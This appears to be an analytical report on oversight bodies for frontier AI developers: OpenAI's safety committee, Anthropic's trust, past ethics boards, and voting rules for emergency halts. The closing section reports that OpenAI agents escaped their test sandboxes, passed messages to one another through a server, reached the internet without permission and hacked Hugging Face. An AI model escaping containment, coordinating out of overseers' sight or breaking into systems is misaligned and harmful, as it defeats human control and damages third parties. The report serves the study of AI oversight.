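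If the approval right is broad, OpenAI can't continue a training run that the committee considers unsafe. If it is narrow, the committee can review the run, ask for safeguards and block the eventual release, but it can't stop the run itself. The narrow reading fits the public evidence better, though the wording also allows the broad one. The unpublished contract may show which is correct, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the relevant language.

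The difference would have mattered during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, when there was no release to block. OpenAI has not said publicly that the committee ordered the pauses that followed.

The nonprofit's board can remove the PBC's directors and appoint others who will stop the work. To do that, most of its members would have to vote against a board they also sit on, and they might then face a revolt like the one OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

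### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and its chief executive. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback when it used its authority.

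This is the best evidence that the committee has real power over releases. Kolter, the committee's chair, has some interest in showing that it works, but he testified under oath and was fairly specific. The public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed before releasing them. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, while the memorandum gives the committee authority to require them.

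The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management didn't much mind. Nobody has yet seen what happens when the committee says no and the chief executive insists on going ahead.

The committee's power to request information may be the more useful one day to day. If a launch has to wait for the committee's final review, members can delay it by asking for another test, without accusing anyone of recklessness or calling a vote.

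According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the committee had the final say by September 2026 on whether OpenAI released new models, including Astra. If so, it must have cleared the release of a model that OpenAI had rated Critical for its hacking ability. The committee does not appear to have published its reasons. Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's approach to safety after them.

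Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring and doesn't mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's answers

Not For Private Gain published its most detailed criticism of the committee in September 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have replied point by point, but its directors have addressed some of the same issues elsewhere.

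The most convincing criticism concerns staff. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help the nonprofit oversee the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. In November 2025 the campaign had listed staffing for oversight among five indicators to watch over the following year. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, who later co-wrote the September criticism, told the Associated Press at the time that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

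Taylor came close to answering this at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, when he testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". This fairly describes where the engineers work. Five directors aren't expected to run their own hacking tests, and OpenAI promised in its 2024 update that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams.

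But a committee without staff of its own learns mainly what the company's employees think is worth reporting. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the suspicious activity that staff noticed in June 2026. Two or three analysts who worked for the committee and could read the incident logs might have asked more questions. Paragraph 13 would let the nonprofit get that help at the PBC's expense.

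The second complaint is that the two boards are nearly identical. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors on the nonprofit's board before its most recent appointment had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Committee member D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whose companies are also OpenAI customers, joined both boards in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

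OpenAI can reply that Altman is the only director who works for the company, and that the memorandum requires directors on both boards to take annual training in their duties. The PBC's own compliance chief provides that training with outside lawyers. Overlap also means that some directors know the company's plans and can't claim they weren't told. But overlap is harder to defend on this committee, whose purpose is to withhold approval from the PBC when necessary. A director may have to block a launch schedule they have just backed at another meeting. When California approved the restructuring, a critic quoted by LAist wanted "a truly independent body" rather than one that "feels any pull toward profits".

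Secrecy makes both complaints difficult to check. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the committee's papers may describe security holes that an attacker could use, but that isn't a reason to withhold the clause that defines the committee's powers.

The committee's contract could also change. If OpenAI lists its shares, new investors will have views about release dates, and Not For Private Gain calls for confirmation that the committee's rights would survive. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to reduce the rights attached to its special shares, but OpenAI only has to supply material amendments to the committee's contract "promptly", which could be after they take effect.

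### Changes since September 2026

On September 9 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, its second director who does not sit on the PBC's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he also joined the committee, and he attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. In that job he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so his OpenAI roles limit how much he can help the government.

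Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline in paragraph 14. California's text specifies a "current" director, which might mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's version has no such wording, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that he counts.

The committee now appears to have five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The last three sit on both boards, so if the committee decides by simple majority, they can outvote the two who don't.

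In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He listed slowing development among the things companies can do about it, which suggests that he would like the committee to look beyond releases. He also said outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It would be hard to judge the committee that way at the moment because nearly everything it does is confidential.

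The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover when the committee used its powers, what resources the committee had and how it learned of security incidents. A missing report would be far easier to prove in court than a director's improper motive.

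California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had been supervising OpenAI, announced a lawsuit against it on November 16. His office had opened an investigation in September, after the Hugging Face attack, and then served a subpoena for more information about the security of OpenAI's models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations and endangering state and private computer systems (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). It also alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

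The court has not yet ruled on any of this. The case may still reveal more about the committee than OpenAI has disclosed, since the two formal delays became public only through an earlier trial. The committee's emails and minutes from May to July 2026 would show whether anyone warned its members before the attack and whether they believed they could stop a test.

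## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust check?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses most of Anthropic's directors and can have outsiders examine the company's risk reports. No public document appears to let the trust order Anthropic to stop training a model or hold back a release. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company needs the trust's approval to go ahead with a model only when the case for doing so depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

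### The trustees

Four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October.

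Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with Anthropic. They hold no financial stake in the company, so they lose no money by supporting a delay that could cost founders, investors and employees with shares a great deal.

That protection does not stop trustees from later taking jobs at Anthropic. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a trustee who might want to work at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce this problem.

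Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the current four is known mainly for work on it. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, was known mainly for such work, and he now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be fine for choosing directors, but the trustees will probably need help to judge whether a risk report's tests were any good.

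### The power to choose directors

The trust's main power comes from Class T, a special class of stock with no economic value that Anthropic created in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four.

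The trust has not always filled the board seats it controls. A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who held each seat on October 7. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so on this account the trust's appointees held a majority for only a few weeks. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected.

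Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split three to three that autumn over halting a model, he might have had the deciding vote on whether to overrule his own decision. The trust could have prevented this by filling the vacant board seat it controlled.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its stock market filing, states that the trust's directors will form a majority of the board's "authorized members". That total includes empty seats, so the same thing could happen again.

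The filing also disclosed five classes of common stock, of which only Class A, with one vote per share, is for sale to the public, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. The founders therefore control a minority of board seats, the trust controls the majority, and public shareholders normally control none. If most of the remaining founders can't agree on a vote, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

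The directors the trust elects don't take orders from it. Like the rest of the board, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. They can therefore consider the cost of a delay when they decide on safety, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in such decisions.

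Accounts of the trust's other powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* story, described a trust that could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. According to Popular AI, the S-1 that Anthropic filed four days later gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Both accounts could be accurate if the trust has vetoes over a few specific matters. The trust does have some rights to advance notice. For example, loops found that Anthropic must tell the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives the trust time to act through its directors, but the right to notice does not itself let the trust block the transfer.

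### Who can overrule the trust?

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A later critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the company had not published the details. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

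loops looked for the override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and didn't find one. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares requires the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. Any override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Nor was a separate voting agreement that might restrict the trust's choice of directors.

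The S-1 describes another group of voters, employees other than the founders, who receive Class E stock that lets them vote on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

If that reading is right, the trust is fairly safe from outside investors who are angry about a delayed product. It is much less safe in a dispute with the founders if the staff side with them. OpenAI's board lost that kind of dispute in 2023, even though employees had no formal vote and could only threaten to resign.

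### Approval when competitors are dangerous too

The trust's other powers come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The most important one concerns the marginal-risk argument, the claim that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already create.

Suppose a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, and its safeguards stop most attempts but not all. That risk might be unacceptable if no other model could provide the same help. But if three competitors already sell equally capable models with weaker safeguards, an attacker could use one of those instead, so a fourth model adds little risk. Each of the four companies can make this argument about the other three, so all of them might keep selling models that none would have sold alone.

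Anthropic allows itself to use the marginal-risk argument, with conditions. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe any benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Version 3.0 of the policy introduced the rule in February 2026, and the change log lists no later amendment to it.

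The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the marginal risk argument plays a major role. It is probably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the report and would have to submit to the vote. They could avoid the vote by describing marginal risk as a secondary consideration. The trustees receive the report and the staff's criticisms either way, so they could object, but there is no procedure for settling the disagreement.

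The timing also weakens the approval right. An institutional review board must approve a study before it begins, whereas Anthropic's trust would approve a risk report that comes out every three to six months and covers models already on sale. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, which the policy does not require the trust to approve. Customers could have been using a model for months before the trustees voted on it. The policy does not specify whether Anthropic would have to withdraw the model if the trustees refused approval.

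### Outside review at the trust's request

Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the trust the right to request an external review of a risk report, a veto over the choice of reviewers, and regular briefings.

The trust's right to request a review matters because the policy requires Anthropic to commission a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The trust can decide for itself that the second condition is met, but Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable.

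A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research, either because it could replace the company's researchers or because AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that steady overall progress does not meet the speed test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI to do its research without triggering the automatic review.

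The trust can now ask for a review of the whole report or only some sections, regardless of the model's abilities. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, but the trust must approve them. The trust can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company, but it can't appoint its own. The review can be public or private, and the policy doesn't specify who decides.

External reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their findings may reach the trustees about five weeks after the report. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the external review first. Until then, trustees who have to approve a marginal-risk report could wait for the reviewers' findings before they vote, since the policy sets them no deadline. METR published a review of this kind, covering part of a risk report, in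 October 2026.

The briefings may help more in ordinary times. They cover model training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses, so the trustees can hear about a model well before it appears in a risk report. But Anthropic has not committed to holding them at any particular frequency, or to calling the trustees when something goes wrong. It has promised to tell the board promptly about confirmed violations that involve a material safety risk, but it does not mention the trust in that promise.

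### From a promise to pause to a freedom to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause both development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind, as GovAI recounts. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for highly capable models. Anthropic recommends that developers of these models make a strong argument that even the most powerful governments could not steal and misuse them. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its critical AI development work, and publish its findings. It no longer promises to wait until it can make that argument.

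Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which a careful company that pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead and loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument against pausing is reasonable if competitors would carry on regardless and if Anthropic's presence among the leaders makes AI safer. Outsiders cannot easily test the second assumption, and it suits Anthropic's commercial interest in continuing to sell its models. A pause might also put pressure on competitors or give governments time to act.

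Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that its risks are contained, Anthropic also promises to match their precautions and to delay its own work until it does. Anthropic only says it "would strongly consider" pausing in what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards.

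These terms give a reviewer less to enforce. In 2025 a trustee could ask whether the required safeguards were in place. Now the trustee must also ask how close competitors are and how good their precautions are, and the answers depend partly on models that nobody outside those companies has seen. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

The old promise to pause was weaker than it looked, though, because Anthropic also defined the safeguards and could often avoid a pause by adjusting them. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders, and later that month it applied the standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users. That explanation may well be correct.

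On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but found that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0. The timing is a reason to ask whether Anthropic changed the rule to avoid being bound by it, but it doesn't prove that. The company had already published the kind of risk analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

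Even so, the old wording was better for a reviewer. It was unconditional, so Anthropic could get out of it only by breaking it or publicly rewriting it, and people noticed when it did. The new promise is conditional and can stop applying if a few executives conclude that a competitor is catching up.

### What the trust could do in an emergency

Suppose Anthropic faced the hypothetical case from earlier, in which a company discovers on a Friday night that a half-trained model is good at hacking. The trustees may not hear about it until their next briefing. If someone calls them sooner, they can urge the chief executive to stop the run, but he doesn't have to agree. They can request an external review, but reviewers have weeks to comment, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop work while they do. The trustees' approval right is unlikely to help either, because it applies to a risk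 report that nobody has written yet.

That leaves the board, which can give the chief executive orders or dismiss him. If the trust's four seats are full and all four directors want to stop the run, they can outvote the other three. If any of the four don't want to stop it, the trustees can replace them with directors who do. This would take days at least, and the new directors would have to learn about the model before they could vote sensibly. The founders and employees might try to overrule the trust in the meantime.

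OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better placed to stop a release, since it can require a halt without replacing anyone. But three of its five members also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic's trustees are independent of its management and investors, so they may find it easier to say no if a decision reaches them.

Anthropic's management paused general releases in November 2026, and under the policy, Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can also end the pause. They would need the trust's approval only if they relied heavily on the marginal-risk argument in a risk report.

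## Who should sit on a review board, and what have earlier boards shown?

Technology companies set up ethics boards years before OpenAI had its Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic had its trust. Google dissolved one after nine days. Most of the board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, resigned in protest. Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint safety board, but Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Meta has to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts.

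Schuett and colleagues break the design of such a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision procedure and resources. The four boards offer rough evidence about which choices matter most, but they are too few to settle the question, and only the joint board dealt with the release of frontier models.

### Four earlier boards

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. The announcement, Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), named eight members, including a philosopher, a mathematician, a former US deputy secretary of state and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were due to meet four times that year, starting in April, to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Time reported that within a week, one person had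 declined the invitation and Google employees had petitioned against another. Google ended the council on April 4.

The choice of members explains this outcome fairly well, because the dispute was about who sat on the council. Schuett and colleagues suggest leaving the first appointments to a formation committee with enough time and expertise, as Meta did. That might have helped, but such a committee could have picked the same people. The council ended too early to show whether its advice would have changed anything.

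Axon's board lasted about four years. Its 12 members included academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. The board had some successes. Axon kept facial recognition off its cameras on the board's advice and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

In spring 2022, after more than a year of study, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. The trial would have used a drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. On June 2, days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced a much bigger plan to station such drones in schools and other public places. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, who had chaired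 the board, said he had "begged" Smith to consult it first, as its operating principles required. Nine members resigned on June 6.

The board's vote didn't stop Smith because the board could only advise. That doesn't fully explain the resignations, since the members had always known Axon could reject their advice, and Axon had done so before. This time Axon also skipped a consultation it had promised, and the board had no way to enforce the promise. A board with binding powers might have stopped the drones, but Axon might never have agreed to create one.

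Resigning achieved more than voting, at least at first. Axon paused the project the same day, Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported. But members can use that leverage only once. That September, Axon introduced a new advisory council led by one of its own executive vice presidents, and in July 2023 it bought a Belgian drone maker. In December 2025, a Canadian police force began testing facial recognition on Axon's cameras, the Daily Herald reported.

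The joint Deployment Safety Board had more formal authority. Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them on GPT-4. A model that reached certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or downstream deployment. The companies do not appear to have published the names of the board's members.

According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 in India before its public release without the joint board's approval. An employee told one of OpenAI's independent directors about the test after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, adds that Altman told directors in winter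 2022 that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

A later dispute was over whether a model needed review at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting…* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo.

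The most likely explanation for these failures is that the board lacked independent information. It could review only what the two companies brought to it, and the directors who might have enforced its decisions also relied on management. This explanation is only plausible, because most of the evidence comes from press accounts and a witness in a hostile lawsuit. Microsoft may also have thought that a limited test didn't count as a release.

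Meta's Oversight Board took its first cases in 2020 and had 22 members in 2023. Meta funds a trust, whose trustees manage a separate company that contracts with the members. The board's rulings bind Meta because of these contracts. Meta may have found it easier to agree to this because restoring a deleted post costs it very little. Halting the release of a frontier model, by contrast, could cost its developer billions of dollars. The Oversight Board therefore shows that a company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions, but not that it would do so when those decisions are expensive.

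### Responsibilities

Schuett and colleagues list six possible jobs for a board, each with a drawback. A board that advises the company's directors can influence research priorities and partnerships as well as individual models, but only if the directors care about its advice. A board that reviews releases can examine a specific decision at an important moment, but it may miss dangers that arise earlier.

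A board can also help with risk assessments by pointing out missing hazards or commissioning an outside test, but the company's own teams may then check less carefully because they expect the board to catch mistakes. Reviewing the company's risk management as a whole overlaps with internal audit and takes more time and specialised knowledge than most part-time members have. Interpreting the company's ethical principles takes less effort but does little good if employees see the principles as public relations.

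The sixth job is to be a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider this promising but delicate, because a badly handled report could make things worse. The Indian test is a good argument for having such a contact, because a director found out only when an employee happened to mention it. A formal channel would have made finding out less dependent on luck.

A board also needs to review trials. Smith described the facial recognition test in Canada as "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, and a company could describe the Indian test similarly. If a board reviews only launches, managers can give thousands of people access to a model without review by calling it research. Treating any use by people outside the company as deployment would close most of this gap, though it would not cover training or internal use.

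### Inside or outside the company

Employees who serve on an internal board know whom to ask and how the company really works. But management can disband the board, and members who oppose a profitable project may damage their careers. Outsiders can object more freely and could serve several developers at once, which would spread the cost and build experience. But they take longer to understand the company and depend on it for most of their information. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong outside board, because it would reduce their power.

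*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a safety committee made up of company directors. Directors have legal authority that an ethics board lacks, including the power to replace the chief executive. But Fan and Nguyen also explain that investors in start-ups usually insist on board seats and often control the board. A legally required committee would achieve little if the investors' representatives filled it.

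Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" to ethics. His experience supports this view, since Axon replaced the board within months and the old board's reports disappeared from the company's website.

### Members

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. A board that rules on training runs needs someone who can read test results and someone who understands computer security, because the urgent question may be whether the model is still contained. A lawyer can explain what the board may order and what the company must report. Google's council had experts in privacy, drones and language processing, which suited a discussion of facial recognition. It had no obvious specialist in computer security.

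Public-interest members speak for people who bear the risks without buying the product. Axon's customers are mostly police forces, and its ethics board insisted that the company treat the community as its ultimate customer. Axon responded by creating a separate Community Advisory Coalition. According to a shareholder proposal quoted by The Markup, Axon did not seek meaningful input from the coalition or the ethics board before it announced the drones. A voting seat would probably have been more useful than a second advisory group.

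Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues examined had between 10 and 20 members. Larger boards can take more cases and bring in more kinds of experience, but smaller ones reach agreement more easily. A single conflict of interest matters more on a small board. Senior people find it easier to get executives to listen, although junior people often do much of the work.

The best test of a board member's independence is what they would lose by voting to halt a release or a training run. Employees could lose a promotion or their jobs, shareholders could lose money, and a customer might lose early access to a product its business needs. Close relatives' interests also matter, and the rules for research review boards and for Anthropic's outside reviewers cover them. Future jobs matter too, because a member can later go to work for the company, as one of Anthropic's trustees did.

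This test is much stricter than a rule that bars only employees. If a seat on the board of OpenAI's business counted as a conflict of interest, only two of the five members of its Safety and Security Committee could vote.

A board that excludes everyone with an interest in its decisions loses useful knowledge, because customers know how a product fails in practice and investors know what a delay would do to the company. But a delay hurts investors and large customers immediately, as it does a chief executive, so they are likely to favour release, even though investors also have some reason to fear a disaster. The simplest solution is to let them give evidence but not vote. Engineers can take part on the same terms. Microsoft's 20-member internal ethics committee regularly invited engineers to its working groups.

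A company that picks every new member can change the board's direction over a few years without dismissing anyone, so Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if its members choose their own successors. Such a board may become a group of friends, which is a reason to let outsiders nominate candidates, as the public can for Meta's Oversight Board.

Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. The company should never be able to remove members because it disliked their decisions. Short terms can undermine this protection, as they may at OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Members of Meta's Oversight Board can serve up to nine years, in three-year terms.

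### Pay, staff and information

Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting attended, and travel expenses. With two official meetings a year, that came to about $15,000 plus travel. Meta's board members work part-time and reportedly earn six-figure salaries. Low pay limits how much work a company can expect from busy experts, but generous pay gives members a reason to protect their seats, which is harmless only if management can't remove them.

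A board also needs funding, and Schuett and colleagues see companies and philanthropists as the only realistic sources. A company that pays each year can threaten to stop. Meta reduced this problem by funding its Oversight Board's trust several years in advance. The board's budget was $20 million a year, or about $900,000 per member, though much of it presumably paid for staff and casework. Axon's board relied on the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to do research and draft its reports.

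A safety board needs its own lawyer as well as its own researchers. People disagreed about whether OpenAI's lawyers had said that GPT-4 Turbo could skip review. A board with its own lawyer could have decided for itself whether it had jurisdiction, though the company's lawyers could still have argued against it.

A board can't do its job unless it knows what is happening at the company. Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but needed the company's leaders to keep directors informed, Piedmont Exedra reported. She came to doubt that directors could trust what the chief executive told them. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to compare several sources, because reports from management may be too positive and reports from whistleblowers too negative. For a frontier developer, those sources should include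 automatic records of which models are running and who has access to them. The joint board would have learned from such records that people in India were using GPT-4.

### Voting when there are only hours

Meta's Oversight Board decides by a majority of the members present and doesn't allow anyone to vote on another member's behalf. It normally meets once a year, with special meetings for emergencies. Other boards could require a majority of all their members, or a larger majority for some decisions. A high quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) stops a few people from deciding for everyone, but it can also prevent the board from acting, especially at night.

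Suppose a developer's review board has seven members. One runs a company that is a major customer, and another works for a fund that owns shares in the developer. At 11 p.m., engineers report that a half-trained model may have escaped its test environment and ask the board whether to halt the training run before morning. Of the five members without a conflict of interest, one is on a flight and four join the call. Three of those four want to halt the run. Both members with conflicts also join, and they want it to continue.

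If all six vote, the result is a 3–3 tie. If the conflicted members recuse themselves, the vote is 3–1 for a halt. The halt would still fail if the rule requires a majority of all seven members, because it would then need four votes, and any one of the four voters could block it.

Suppose one of the three members who want a halt misses the call. The remaining voting members split 2–1, but they can't reach a quorum of four unless recused members count towards it. If they do count, recused members can prevent a vote by leaving the call.

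| Rules | Four unconflicted members attend (3–1 for a halt) | Three unconflicted members attend (2–1 for a halt) |
|---|---|---|
| No recusal; quorum of four; majority of votes cast | 3–3 tie, so no decision | 2–3, so the run continues |
| Recusal; quorum of four, excluding recused members; majority of votes cast | Run halts | No quorum, so no decision |
| Recusal; quorum of three of the five eligible members; majority of votes cast | Run halts | Run halts |
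| Recusal; same quorum of three; majority of all seven members | One vote short, so no decision | Two votes short, so no decision |

In four of the eight cases the board makes no decision, so the default determines what happens to the training run. The run continues overnight if the engineers need an order from the board to stop it, but stays paused if they have to pause it until the board allows it to continue. The way the chair phrases the question can also determine the outcome, because a tie defeats a motion to halt the run as well as a motion to continue it.

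Pausing is the better default for one night. The developer loses some hours of computing time, while an escaped model could do irreversible damage. The default becomes harder to defend as the pause gets longer. Under the last set of rules in the table, resuming the run would take four votes from the five eligible members, so any two could keep it paused indefinitely.

The third set of rules works best in an emergency, provided the company decides beforehand who has a conflict of interest. Otherwise, members could lose time arguing about each other's shareholdings. The board could also keep a rota of members on call, or let a small committee order a temporary halt. Either arrangement gives a few people a lot of power. In the example, two votes are enough to stop a training run that may cost millions of dollars a day, so the halt should expire after a few days unless a fuller meeting renews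 it.

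## How is work halted in an emergency, and who may restart it?

OpenAI stopped and restarted work several times in the summer of 2026, and its own accounts are the fullest public record of how a frontier developer halts and resumes work. On-call staff handled the first alarms. The first restart failed within about a day, and OpenAI has not said who approved the restarts.

OpenAI's own AI agents caused the trouble. They escaped their isolated test environments through flaws in an internal server, used the server to leave messages for one another, and broke into Hugging Face with the help of passwords they found online.

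### May to early July: missed signs and a failed restart

On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. By May 26, agents had reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access around that time, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). No public record shows anyone deciding whether to stop the training.

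On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. They may have thought the test was working as intended, since a hacking evaluation is meant to test what a model can hack.

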